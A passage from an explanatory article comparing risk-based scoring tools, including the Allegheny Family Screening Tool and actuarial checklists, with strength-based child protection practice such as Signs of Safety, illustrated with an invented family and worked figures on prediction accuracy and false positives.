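# Strength-based and risk-based assessment in child protection, and whether data tools can serve both

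## What child protection agencies decide and what they assess

Child protection agencies are public bodies that respond to reports of child abuse and neglect. Their workers decide which families to investigate, which to help and which children to remove from home, often quickly and on partial information. Two traditions of assessment guide these decisions. Risk-based assessment estimates how likely a child is to be harmed, using features that were common in past cases where harm followed. Some agencies now have software that calculates this estimate from records they already hold. Strength-based assessment begins with what a family does well, whom it can rely on and how it has coped before. The worker and the family then build on these strengths to plan for the child's safety. Trauma-informed practice, which often accompanies this approach, also considers what parents and children have lived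 through.

In the United States, each state runs its own system within federal law. The Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act defines maltreatment, at minimum, as an act or failure to act by a parent or caretaker that results in death, serious harm or sexual abuse, or creates an imminent risk of serious harm. Most of the work concerns neglect. The Child Welfare League of America's summary *The Nation's Children* (2026) puts neglect at 65.4 per cent of maltreatment in fiscal 2024 and physical abuse at 15.7 per cent.

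### The path of a case

The following family is invented. A school reports a six-year-old who is often hungry and often absent. The mother is 24. She grew up partly in foster care, receives treatment for depression and has one earlier referral, which the agency screened out. She left a violent partner three months ago. A grandmother who lives nearby collects the child most days.

A case like this begins with a referral, a report to the agency that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child. State laws require most professionals who work with children to make a referral when they suspect maltreatment. The Children's Bureau's annual federal count, *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), reports that professionals made 70.9 per cent of the referrals that agencies accepted, with education staff alone making 21.1 per cent. The hotline worker has the caller's account and any information in the agency's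 records. In this case, that means the hunger, the absences, the earlier referral and perhaps the mother's own childhood file. School staff may well know the grandmother by sight but have little reason to mention her, and they may know nothing about the partner.

Screening is the decision whether to investigate. Workers screen a referral out when it does not concern abuse or neglect, when it contains too little information to act on, or when another agency should respond. US agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in fiscal 2024 and screened in 47.1 per cent of them, according to *Child maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026). This is a post on Child Welfare Monitor, a blog that uses the federal data and criticises recent efforts to reduce intervention in families. CWLA gives a lower total of 4,087,496, probably because it leaves out the estimate for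 states that do not report the referrals they screen out. The screened-in share was 57.6 per cent in 2017. Child Welfare Monitor blames the fall on a change of ideology among legislators and agency heads, while some states credit more consistent intake procedures, including structured screening forms.

The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, which the legislature's oversight committee adopted in October 2026, lists common critiques of the state's intake. Two of them are that screeners do not link repeated referrals and that they fail to tell neglect from poverty. Both could apply to the invented family, in which a hungry child has one old referral on file.

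If the agency screens the referral in, a worker makes contact. States often set a deadline of 24 hours for the most urgent cases and several days for the rest. The Children's Bureau calculated that in fiscal 2023 the mean of 44 states' average response times was 102 hours and the median was 69. Each worker completed about 66 responses that year, more than one a week. The worker sees the home and talks to the parents, the child and people such as doctors and teachers. The partner, the depression and the grandmother's part in the child's day are likely to come up only at this stage. Under Kentucky's current rules, the Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *C2.12 Structured Decision Making Safety and Risk Assessments*, the worker should normally assess safety before leaving a child in the home, must submit the form within three working days of the deadline for first contact, and has 45 working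 days for the whole investigation.

An investigation ends in a finding. "Substantiated" means the worker believes that maltreatment, as state law defines it, took place. "Unsubstantiated" means the evidence was too weak or the events did not meet the definition. Of the children who received a response in fiscal 2024, 15.8 per cent counted as victims and 56.2 per cent had an unsubstantiated finding. Neither label reliably shows what happened at home. Child Welfare Monitor cites studies in which a referral alone predicted later referrals and developmental problems almost as well as a substantiated one. A further 13.9 per cent of the children received an alternative response, which some states offer to lower-risk families. In these cases, the worker assesses the family's strengths, difficulties and need for services but makes no finding.

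The agency's next step depends on the finding, the child's safety and how likely the worker thinks further maltreatment is. According to the Children's Bureau's public factsheet *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020), the agency may close the case if there is little or no risk, or refer the family to voluntary or community services if the risk is low to moderate. If the risk is higher, it may offer services in the home and, if the parents refuse, ask a court to order the services.

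Removal means taking a child from home into foster or other state care. It can happen on the day of the first visit, before a court hears evidence, or after months of services that have not worked. Child Trends' *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026) reports that 169,045 children entered foster care in fiscal 2025 and 337,381 were in care at the end of that year. Neglect was a reason for 64 per cent of the entries and physical abuse for 13 per cent.

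Federal law requires a court hearing within 12 months of a child's entry into care, and every 12 months after that, to decide where the child will live permanently. By then the worker has a record of visits, treatment and earlier hearings, far more than the screener had. Return home is the plan for most children, and it accounted for 48 per cent of exits from care in the same figures. The court timetable can work against parents, and Child Trends points out that recovery from addiction often does not fit it.

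### Safety, risk and needs

Workers make three kinds of assessment along this path. People confuse them easily, since many of the same facts enter all three.

In a safety assessment, a worker judges whether a child is in danger now. Arkansas and Kentucky both use Structured Decision Making, a set of forms from the nonprofit organisation Evident Change. In the Arkansas version, described in Evident Change's *SDM Combined Assessments Procedure Manual* (2026), the worker checks for 14 possible threats, the last of which is an open category. The threats include serious physical harm, a caregiver's failure to meet the child's immediate need for food or supervision, and domestic violence that puts the child in imminent danger. If no threat is present, the worker judges the child safe. If one is present, the worker tries to make a plan that lets the child stay at home. The plan requires a caregiver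 who is able and willing to take part, and at least one other adult who was not involved in the allegation and will help. If no plan is possible, the decision is "unsafe" and the child leaves the home.

The assessment of the invented family depends largely on details that the school could not supply. The child is often hungry in class, and the worker has to find out whether a caregiver is failing to meet the immediate need for food. The mother's depression is a threat only if it seriously impairs her care at present, and the former partner is a threat only if his behaviour still puts the child in imminent danger. The grandmother, who does not appear in the allegation, could be the adult on whom a safety plan depends.

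A risk assessment estimates the likelihood of future harm, or of a stand-in for it. Kentucky's workers place each family at one of four levels, from low to very high, according to how likely it is to come back to the agency within 12 to 18 months. The Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services warns that the level is not a prediction of recurrence. It puts the family in a group whose members return more or less often than others. Facts like the mother's depression and her own childhood enter such an estimate, though she cannot change her childhood.

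A needs assessment is a judgement of what help a child or family requires. In Evident Change's *SDM Ongoing Tools Procedure Manual* (2025), also for Arkansas, the worker rates each caregiver from *a* (a strength) to *d* (a direct contribution to a safety threat) in areas such as basic needs, social support, mental health and past trauma. The worker also rates each child on a similar scale for trauma, schooling, health and relationships. Some facts that would raise a risk estimate can receive neutral or favourable ratings on this form. A parent who manages a mental health problem effectively receives a *b*, which is neither a strength nor a need. A parent who has been through a traumatic event and has kept up or resumed daily life receives an *a*, a better rating than a parent with no known trauma receives. The worker then lists the *a* ratings and decides which to use in the family's plan.

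The three conclusions can differ. The hypothetical child may be safe tonight because the grandmother is close by, while the family falls into a high-risk group and mainly needs money for food and help with getting to school. A baby is in danger now if a parent passes out drunk beside them, but a parent with no record may still get a low risk score. Kentucky's rules let workers open a case at low or moderate risk when a safety threat remains, and leave a high-risk case unopened when the parent has made significant progress on old problems. A high risk score is therefore not evidence of present danger, and it does not identify the help that would lower the risk.

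### Ways of reaching a judgement

Assessment methods differ in whether a worker or a fixed rule combines the facts, and on what basis. The Dutch researchers van der Put, Hermanns and colleagues (2016) describe the main types in *Detection of unsafety in families with parental and/or child developmental problems*. In unaided judgement, the worker weighs the facts using experience, knowledge and intuition. A consensus checklist adds a list of factors that experts consider important, but the list has no empirical basis. In structured clinical judgement, the list is based on research, but the worker still weighs the facts. An actuarial tool is a short checklist whose items and weights come from statistics on past cases, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a result.

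The California Family Risk Assessment, which dates from 1998, is a typical actuarial tool. It has 20 items, ten for future abuse and ten for future neglect. The points for each answer are added into separate abuse and neglect totals, and cut-off scores convert each total into a level from low to very high. The family is assigned the higher of the two levels. A worker who thinks the result is too low may raise it by one level with a supervisor's agreement, but may not lower it. Circumstances that administrators have agreed on in advance can also move any case to very high. Kentucky's tool likewise has separate abuse and neglect scores. Its workers answer "no" or "none of the above" when they cannot find something out, so a family about which the agency knows little can end up with a lower score than it otherwise would.

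A predictive risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model that scores families automatically from administrative records. Nobody fills in a form, and the score can be ready before any worker has met the family, so agencies can use it at screening, when the worker knows least. However, the model can only use recorded facts. A public database may well show that a mother spent years in foster care and had an earlier referral, but it is unlikely to show that a grandmother collects the child.

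Strengths and protective factors are easily confused. A strength is an ability, relationship or past success of a particular family, which a worker can learn about by asking and can build into a plan. A protective factor is a measurable feature of a child, family or setting that is linked with less harm or better recovery. The grandmother's daily help is a strength whether or not anyone has studied it, but "has a relative living nearby" would be a protective factor only if data on many families showed that children with a relative nearby fare better.

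Agencies have no complete record of harm, so developers build statistical tools to predict a proxy outcome, a recorded event such as a removal or a new referral. A false positive is a flagged family for which the event does not follow, and a false negative is an unflagged family for which it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 families will experience a removal and that a tool flags 100 families, including 12 of those 20. The tool produces 88 false positives and eight false negatives. Houston (2014), in *Meta-Theoretical Paradigms Underpinning Risk in Child Welfare*, accepts that some actuarial tools predict well and give consistent results, but considers these errors a continuing problem when the event is as rare as serious abuse.

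False positives and false negatives are both measured against the proxy. A low score therefore counts as correct if a child suffers at home and no one records it, and a high score counts as correct if an agency removes a child without good reason.

### Two strands of history

US agencies adopted risk checklists in the 1980s, while researchers were trying out statistical methods. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) examined 50 publications on such methods in American child welfare. The early ones, mostly from 1985 to 1990, compared children in different kinds of placement, using a technique that separates groups by their characteristics. A machine-learning system called PLACECON offered help with placement decisions as early as 1986. The data were limited and of doubtful quality, but this began to change in 1995, when the federal government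 started to fund computerised case management in the states. Later actuarial tools were built on the resulting records. Supporters of actuarial tools and supporters of professional judgement disagreed so sharply that the scholars White and Walsh wrote of the "risk assessment wars", a phrase that Houston repeats. Machine learning returned to the field around 2015, and in 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the first automated score for screening referrals.

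The strengths perspective took shape in social work around 1990, at first largely outside child protection. Much of the early work came from the University of Kansas, where Charles Rapp and others had been working with adults with severe mental illness. Ann Weick, Rapp and two colleagues set out the approach in a 1989 article, and a collection that Dennis Saleebey edited in 1992 made it widely known. These writers objected that social work described its clients mainly by what was wrong with them, and argued that it was better to start with people's abilities and aims. Similar approaches developed within child protection. A 1989 New Zealand law established the family group conference, a meeting in which relatives and friends make their own plan for a child's safety, and during the 1990s practitioners in Western Australia developed Signs of Safety, a strength-based casework method.

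Algorithm developers took up little of this. Of the 50 publications that Saxena and colleagues reviewed, 28 had the risk of future maltreatment as the outcome. Only 22 per cent used a child's strengths as predictors, while 60 per cent included traumatic experiences, which the reviewers classed among the child's risks.

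## The case for scoring risk

Supporters of risk scores first point to the conditions in which hotline workers make decisions. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Screeners there could already look up public records on everyone named in a call, including siblings and other adults at the address, but they didn't have time to read and weigh them all. No rule set how much a given record should count, either. The department's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), written by the researchers who built the county's scoring model, points out that a father's recent criminal record might help to decide one child's referral and be ignored in another's.

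A child can die when an agency misses signs of danger. FREOPP, a think tank that argues for predictive models, calls most failures in child protection "failures of recognition", in which the agency had the warning signs but nobody considered them together. Allegheny's records give this some support. The model's developers found 21 children who died or suffered critical injuries from maltreatment more than 50 days after someone had called the county about them. Staff had screened out ten of the 21. The developers could calculate a score for 18 of the earlier calls. Half of these scored 15 or more out of 20, so the model would have drawn attention to some of the children, but the lower scores for the other half might have reassured the screener.

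Allegheny County used no assessment tool before August 2016. When researchers applied the county's screening model to old referrals, they found that staff had screened out 27 per cent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones, according to an earlier edition of *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county Department of Human Services' public page on the model. Supporters of risk scoring object to both errors, since the first leaves a child in possible danger without a visit and the second puts a family through an investigation for little reason.

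"Highest-risk" here means the model gave a high score, so the percentages show only that the screeners and the model disagreed. Later events suggest the model was often right. Of the children with the highest scores, half of those the county investigated entered foster care within two years, and nine in ten of those it screened out were referred again. Only 1 per cent of the investigated referrals in the lowest-risk group led to a removal. These outcomes also depend on decisions by callers, caseworkers and judges, and are not direct measures of harm.

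Research on judgement in other fields also supports statistical prediction. Zhu, Pan and Zhao (2025), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health*, cite a review of 136 studies by the psychologists Grove and Meehl, who concluded that the great majority favoured it over unaided judgement. There is also an ethical argument. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who reviewed the Allegheny model for the county before its launch, accepted that any system will wrongly stigmatise some families, but held that the county should compare the model with existing practice and that declining to use the most accurate method available would raise its own ethical problems.

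### An actuarial checklist

To build an actuarial tool, researchers take a large set of past cases and record what workers knew about each family and what happened next. They keep the features that were more common where harm or a new report followed, give each a few points, and set cut-offs that sort families into groups with different rates of these outcomes. Two workers who give the same answers about a family will always reach the same risk level, which unaided judgement cannot guarantee.

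The neglect scale below and its points are invented, but the scale resembles those in use. The worker completes it after visiting the family from the previous section, and already knows about the mother's depression and her former partner.

| Item | Answer for the invented family | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Current report is for neglect | Yes | 1 |
| Earlier investigations for neglect | None | 0 |
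| Three or more children at home | No | 0 |
| Caregiver has or had a mental health problem | Yes | 1 |
| Caregiver was maltreated as a child | Yes | 1 |
| Violence between adults at home in the past year | Yes | 1 |
| Physical care does not meet the child's needs | Yes, in the worker's view | 1 |

If five points or more means "high", the family is high-risk. The last item decides the result, and it is a matter of judgement. A worker who thinks the child eats properly at home and is hungry at school for some other reason would score it zero, and the family would drop to "moderate".

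The old referral adds no points because the agency never investigated it. California's form also leaves out uninvestigated referrals. The former partner still adds a point, even though the mother left him three months ago. Her depression adds another, whether or not the treatment is working. The grandmother's help cannot lower the total because no item covers it.

Supporters of automated models also criticize checklists. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) argues that a form short enough to complete quickly will leave out relevant facts, that subjective items let bias in, and that workers make mistakes filling it in. About two thirds of US states use a version of the Structured Decision Making risk tool, but few agencies have tested their forms on local cases.

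The county also cites a California study led by Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers of the Allegheny model. Her team compared the 7 per cent of children whom a predictive model rated at very high risk with an equally large group from the Structured Decision Making checklist. In the model's group, 74.9 per cent entered foster care, against 50.3 per cent in the checklist's. The checklist is meant to predict new abuse and neglect, so foster care is not quite a fair test of it. However, the model's group also had higher rates of substantiated abuse allegations (33.0 per cent against 12.8) and of three further referrals (29.5 per cent against 12.7).

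### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The Allegheny tool supports one decision, whether to investigate a referral. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse or severe neglect, and such reports made up 17 per cent of the county's total in 2015. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, which would include a report of a hungry child who misses school.

The screener first enters the names of the people involved and checks them against the county's data warehouse, which links administrative records from 21 sources. With one click, the software then builds a history for each child. It produces no score if the warehouse holds only basic details, such as age and address, for everyone on the referral. About one referral in ten had no score in early 2017.

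*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of the model, which replaced the first in late 2018. This version uses child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records, and the area's poverty rate. A third version has followed.

The score predicts removal within two years of the referral. The developers chose removal as the proxy for serious harm because deaths and near-deaths in one county are too few to model, and because removal marks cases that caused grave concern. The county also considers removal fairly independent of its own staff, since a judge decides and all parties have lawyers. The first version also predicted new referrals, but the developers dropped that outcome because high scores could reflect frequent calls in a custody dispute, and because it tended to overrepresent Black children.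 On its current public page, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm", a broader claim than the published method supports.

The developers fitted the second version to past referrals that the county had investigated, 45,801 child records in all. They used 70 per cent of these to build the model and kept 30 per cent to test it. Each record had 451 possible predictors. The method is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability *p*:

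log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact, such as 1 if the child has an earlier referral and 0 if not, and each *b* is its weight. With hundreds of predictors, an ordinary regression can fit accidents of the old data that will not recur. The developers therefore used a regularised form called LASSO, which chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

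prediction error + λ(|*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + …)

The second term is a penalty on large weights. A predictor that reduces the error by less than its penalty gets a weight of zero and drops out. The developers set the strength of the penalty, λ, by repeatedly fitting the model to nine tenths of the training data and checking it on the remaining tenth. The final model had 126 predictors.

The software then converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5 per cent of the child records used to set the scale, so a 20 means the child's predicted chance of removal is in the top 5 per cent. In the test data, about 55 per cent of referrals with a score of 20 led to a removal. If a referral names several children, the screener sees only the highest score.

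Under the rules the county described in 2024, a score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the household triggers the "high-risk protocol". The screener sees this label instead of the number, and the decision defaults to "investigate". A score of 1 to 12 sets the default to "screen out" if every child is at least seven. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and there is no default.

Supervisors can override either default, though under the second version they had to give written reasons for overriding a high-risk one. Overrides are common. Between 2016 and 2018, supervisors screened in only 61 per cent of referrals in the top category, even though the county then called it "mandatory". Neither the investigator who visits the family nor the court ever sees the score.

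### The invented family in the model

The second version's published list of predictors shows which facts about the invented family could count. The child is in the age band from six to eight. The allegation of neglect has its own variable, and so does truancy if the screener records the absences that way. The earlier referral counts if it concerned this child and remains on file, even though the agency screened it out. The mother is in the age band for parents from 20 to 24. If public funds paid for her depression treatment, it counts as a past behavioural health service, and the time since she last used such a service counts too. The child's birth record supplies the mother's education, whether she was married and whether Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery.

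Readers cannot work out the family's score from this list, because the county gives out the weights only on request. The listed facts are also not necessarily causes of harm. The developers warn that a strong predictor may be missing only because it overlaps with another. Contact with services does not always raise a score. In the first version, public benefits were associated with a lower score for 45 per cent of families.

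The model leaves out some important facts. The variables for a parent's own child welfare cases go back only 548 days, so they do not cover the mother's childhood in foster care. The former partner counts only if the screener names him on the referral, and no variable records that the mother left him. If the screener adds the grandmother as another adult, the software can use referrals involving her in the past year, whether she is in jail at the time of the call and whether she was ever on juvenile probation, but it cannot use the fact that she collects the child most days.

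The low-risk default doesn't apply to a six-year-old, so the screener will see either a number up to 17 or the high-risk label.

When evaluators surveyed Allegheny's screeners in 2017, only half were confident that the tool could assess risk. The others doubted it mainly because it did not reflect a family's individual circumstances or expected improvement, for example when services were already helping. The developers answer that the screener hears about the present crisis, while the model summarises a long history that the screener has no time to read. This is a good reason to use both, provided that the screener asks about the facts the model leaves out.

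### How well the tools predict

Researchers usually evaluate such tools by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen child who later experiences the predicted event has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

Zhu and colleagues pooled 28 studies of 27 tools, covering 136,700 children and families. The overall AUC was 0.686, which falls within the range they class as a medium effect (0.639 to 0.714). At that level, if one child in a pair had the predicted outcome and the other did not, the tools would score the first child as higher risk in about 69 of 100 pairs.

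| Type of tool | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|
| Consensus checklist | 0.580 |
| Actuarial tool | 0.662 |
| Structured clinical judgement | 0.751 |
| All tools | 0.686 |

These results suggest that fixed rules do not always outperform people. Structured clinical judgement, in which the worker weighs the factors, did better than actuarial tools by a statistically significant margin. Actuarial tools and consensus checklists did not differ significantly. A 2017 meta-analysis by Claudia van der Put and two colleagues had ranked actuarial tools first.

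The new ranking calls for some caution because the figure for structured judgement rests on 13 results, against 44 for actuarial tools, and most of the tools were tested on different families and different outcomes. The classification is also open to question, because Zhu and colleagues place one version of the Structured Decision Making family risk assessment under structured judgement and California's version under actuarial tools. The meta-analysis does show that a worker's judgement, when well structured, need not make prediction worse.

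Only one of the 27 tools was a computer-run model, an early one from New Zealand with an AUC of 0.760. One result with a wide margin of error is not enough to show whether automated models predict better than forms. Allegheny's second version, which used LASSO, had almost the same AUC, 0.76, on referrals held out for testing. An ordinary logistic regression on the same data had an AUC of 0.64, and two machine-learning methods more complex than LASSO did no better than it did. The developers preferred LASSO partly because a simple set of weights is easier to maintain and check.

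Even experienced developers need to test their models carefully. The developers first reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for the original model, but they had split some siblings between the training and test data. The county later gave a corrected figure of about 0.70.

### What a flag means when removals are rare

An AUC measures how well a tool ranks families, but not how many flagged families will experience the predicted event, which also depends on how common the event is and where the agency sets its threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency receives 10,000 referrals and 500 of them end in removal. A tool flags 1,000 referrals, and 200 of them are among the 500.

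| | Removal follows | No removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 8,700 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The tool does distinguish between levels of risk, since removal follows 20 per cent of flagged referrals and 3.3 per cent of the others, a sixfold difference. But 800 of the 1,000 flags are false positives, and the tool misses 300 removals while catching 200. It classifies about 89 per cent of all referrals correctly, whereas a tool that never flagged anyone would be correct for about 95 per cent.

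The rarer the event, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. If only 100 of the 10,000 referrals ended in removal, and the tool kept the same error rates, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag about 834. Fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct. Deaths are far rarer still, so no tool of similar accuracy could identify the few children who will die without also flagging a very large number who will not.

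Allegheny's published figures are better than those in the example, partly because its test used only referrals that the county had chosen to investigate, among which removal was fairly common. The second version of the tool flagged 23.8 per cent of these referrals, and these included 53.7 per cent of the referrals that led to a removal. Removal followed 47.6 per cent of the flags, so a flagged family was still slightly more likely than not to avoid it. The share of flags followed by removal would probably be lower among all referrals, since children whose referrals were screened out have had a much lower removal rate (5 per cent within two years, against 13 per cent for those screened in).

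A flag of this quality can justify a closer look. An agency might call the school back, send a worker sooner, offer help that the family is free to refuse, or ask a supervisor to read the file. Whether a flag justifies an investigation depends on the harm to families who did not need one, which the Allegheny developers acknowledge. In the invented example, there are four false positives for every true one. Investigating every flagged family is worthwhile only if the average benefit to a family heading for removal is more than four times the average harm to a family that is not. This calculation assumes that investigation benefits the families heading for removal, which trials of scores have to establish.

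A flag cannot justify a removal or a finding of maltreatment. Most of the flagged families in the example will never experience the predicted event, and a flag is not evidence of what a particular parent did. A missing flag does not justify dismissing a worrying call either, since 300 of the 500 removals in the example come from unflagged referrals. Allegheny does not let investigators see the score, so they cannot treat it as evidence against a parent. Its low-risk default makes it more likely that a worrying call will be dismissed, so it depends on supervisors who are willing to override it.

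### Who backs the models in 2026

The most powerful backer of risk scoring in the United States is now the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that helps to fund state child welfare systems. In its March 2026 issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, ACF argues that manual tools take too long, are prone to error and have "minimal predictive accuracy", and that automated models are more accurate and use information that agencies already hold. The pooled AUC of 0.662 for actuarial tools is modest, but better than "minimal" suggests.

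In May the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) offered $6 million for states, territories and tribes to try out predictive analytics in child welfare. Its notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026, HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037), provides for ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 over three years. The uses that interest ACF most include screening hotline calls, flagging high-risk cases during investigations, managing staff workloads, and matching children with foster homes according to the children's strengths and needs. The last of these is one of the few places where the notice mentions strengths.

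Each project must monitor its model over time. The agency has to explain how it will re-examine the weights, check whether its risk threshold suits the local population, and allow for clinical overrides. It must also involve families and community groups in design and oversight.

*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (Administration for Children and Families, 2026) gives the political case for scoring risk. The grants carry out an executive order from President Trump directing ACF to expand states' use of predictive analytics. The agency expects the models to keep low-risk families out of the system and bring high-risk children to attention sooner, and so reduce unnecessary entries into foster care.

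ACF chose the ten recipients in August from 21 applications, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. They are Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Some will use models to sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or reducing paperwork. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, told StateScoop that all the projects concern "decision support, not decision making".

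Advocacy groups are making the same case to the states. In a handout filed with North Carolina's legislature, Safe and Stable Futures credits predictive models with a 23 per cent fall in deaths and near-deaths and a 20 per cent fall in repeat referrals. FREOPP gives the same figures for Allegheny County and describes them as "associated with" the tool there, but does not name the study behind them. Opponents point to possible racial bias and to surveillance of families. The Justice Department was reportedly examining the Allegheny tool in 2023, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026).

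Only a handful of agencies use these models so far, including Allegheny, Los Angeles County, several Colorado counties, Northampton County in Pennsylvania and the state of Idaho. Cost need not stop others from adopting them, because ACF will also pay half of a state's qualifying costs outside the grant programme.

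## The case for starting from family strengths

A risk score can help an agency decide which family to visit. The worker who makes the visit needs to know other things, such as who can look after the child tonight, what the parents already manage and what they are willing to change. Supporters of strength-based practice think that assessment should start there. Their argument has four premises:

- Lists of deficits describe a family's past and not its capacity to protect a child.
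- Parents who feel judged conceal their problems.
- A safety plan needs people and abilities that a list of risks never records.
- Change is easier to build on something that already works.

### The premises and their objections

The invented checklist in the previous section illustrates the complaint about deficits. The mother scored one point because someone maltreated her as a child, which she can never change, and another for violence by a man she has already left. The form had no place to record that she has become better at protecting her child. However, the past is still informative. Actuarial tools built on such lists rank families by risk better than chance, whereas a worker who hears a parent's good intentions cannot yet tell whether they will last. The complaint is therefore a reason to add strengths to the checklist, but not to discard it.

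The evidence that parents hide problems when they feel judged is mostly personal accounts. Social Care Wales' *Guide* (2025), the current official advice in Wales, includes a talk by a social worker who compares frightened parents to patients who understate their drinking to a doctor, and an interview with a mother whose son attended school only 63 per cent of the time. She was certain she would lose her children and was reluctant to listen until a worker asked what she wanted for herself. Social Care Wales chose these accounts to promote the approach. They make it plausible that fear keeps parents from speaking openly, but they cannot show how often this happens or whether talking about strengths makes parents more honest.

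The mother's account also suggests an objection. She was afraid of losing her children, and an agency can still remove children even if its workers take a kinder tone. Parents who know this may only appear to cooperate, which social workers call "disguised compliance". Critics have also long argued that a worker on warm terms with abusive parents may start to overlook the abuse.

According to Social Care Wales, parents want workers to acknowledge their strengths and good intentions, and also to be frank and specific about risks. Its advice does not ask workers to play down their concerns. Parents also want practical help as well as monitoring, and plans whose requirements do not keep changing. Social Care Wales admits that research on parents' views is fairly scarce.

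The need to find people and abilities that can help a family is easier to establish, because agencies that use risk tools have it too. A safety plan under Structured Decision Making, for example, needs a second adult who will help, and a risk score does not identify that adult. Some of these agencies do record strengths, however. Workers in Arkansas rate social support and other strengths on a separate form. A more serious difficulty for the strength-based approach is that some families have nobody suitable. Relatives may live far away, side with a violent partner or have the same problems as the parents.

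The idea of building on what works comes from solution-focused brief therapy, in which the therapist looks for times when the problem was absent or milder. Wise, an English social worker writing in the magazine *Community Care*, suggests asking whether a problem has ever been a little better, and how that happened. A mother who got her child to school every day last March may be able to say what was different then, and doing that again is a more manageable task than "stop neglecting your child".

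But the difference in March may have been outside her control, such as a shift pattern or a benefit payment that arrived on time. A reader who commented on Wise's article called strength-based work "a fig leaf for cuts", a way of telling families to help themselves while services disappear. That criticism is fair when an agency records a family's strengths and then offers no help.

The argument for starting from family strengths is largely right about what risk lists leave out, which anyone can check by reading the forms. Testing its claims about how parents respond requires studies of families. Researchers have linked good working relationships between parents and workers with better outcomes for children, but parents who get on well with their worker may have had less serious problems to begin with.

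### How Signs of Safety works

Signs of Safety is the best-known attempt to turn this argument into a procedure. Andrew Turnell and Steve Edwards developed it with about 150 practitioners in Western Australia during the 1990s, and the state adopted it everywhere in 2008. By 2017, nearly 200 agencies in 15 countries were using it in some form. The WA Government's current rules are in *The Western Australia Signs of Safety Child Protection Practice Framework* (2026).

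The worker and the family fill in a single page, known as a map, under three questions.

| Question | What they record |
|---|---|
| What are we worried about? | Past harm, future danger and complicating factors |
| What is working well? | Strengths and existing safety |
| What needs to happen? | Safety goals and next steps |

Past harm means confirmed abuse or neglect. The entry states who did what, when, and how it affected the child. Danger is what the agency fears will happen if nothing changes. A complicating factor makes it harder to keep the child safe but does not itself harm the child. Mental illness, drug use and poverty usually count as complicating factors, and the WA Government tells workers not to mistake them for the danger.

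The worker writes a danger statement for each danger, a sentence or two on who is worried, which of the parents' behaviour worries them and what could happen to the child. Parents should be able to understand the statement even if they disagree with it, so workers describe behaviour and avoid labels. Instead of "she is an alcoholic", they write how many cans she drinks a day. Young children can contribute through a drawing of three houses, one for worries, one for good things and one for dreams.

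The method depends most on distinguishing strengths from demonstrated protection. A strength counts as existing safety only when somebody has used it over time to protect the child from the danger in question.

*Signs of Safety Comprehensive Briefing Paper* (Turnell and Murphy, 2017) describes a real case, mapped in 2013, that shows how strict this test is. The agency had heard of 21 fights between a couple with three young children in less than a year, and in the last of them the four-year-old cut her foot badly on broken glass. The family also had many strengths. The children were well fed, the eldest was doing well at school, the mother had given up cannabis, both parents wanted treatment, and grandparents nearby could calm them down. These strengths together were not enough to keep the children at home, and Turnell and Murphy count only one instance of existing safety, the agreement under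 which the children went to live with those grandparents.

Each danger statement has a matching safety goal, which describes what the agency must see before it closes the case. The *Danger statement and safety goal guide*, a practice document for social workers, excludes attendance at a parenting course or clinic from the goal, because attendance does not prove that anything has changed at home. Where possible, the goal also states how long the change must last. In the 2013 case, it was six months after the children's return.

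Everyone involved then rates the child's safety from 0 to 10. Ten means the child is safe enough for the agency to close the case. Zero means further abuse is certain or, in another common wording, that the child cannot live at home. The worker asks each person why they chose their number and what would raise it by one. The *Safety scale guide* recommends that workers give their own rating last so it does not influence the others. An agency usually closes a case when everyone gives at least a 7.

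These ratings are useful mainly for showing where people disagree. They have little in common with an Allegheny score. A 4 does not represent a 40 per cent probability, and an agency cannot use the ratings to rank families because each family's scale refers to its own danger and goal.

The last part is the safety plan. The parents recruit a safety network of relatives, friends and neighbours, who must know what the danger is. Many parents find this shaming, but the network cannot watch for a danger it does not know about. The agency sets its "bottom lines", the conditions that any plan must meet, and the network works out how to meet them. The plan sets out whom the child should call when frightened, and the family practises it at a calm time. A timetable, called a trajectory, lists the steps towards closing the case. The network is supposed to carry on after the agency has left.

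### Strengths and danger in one assessment

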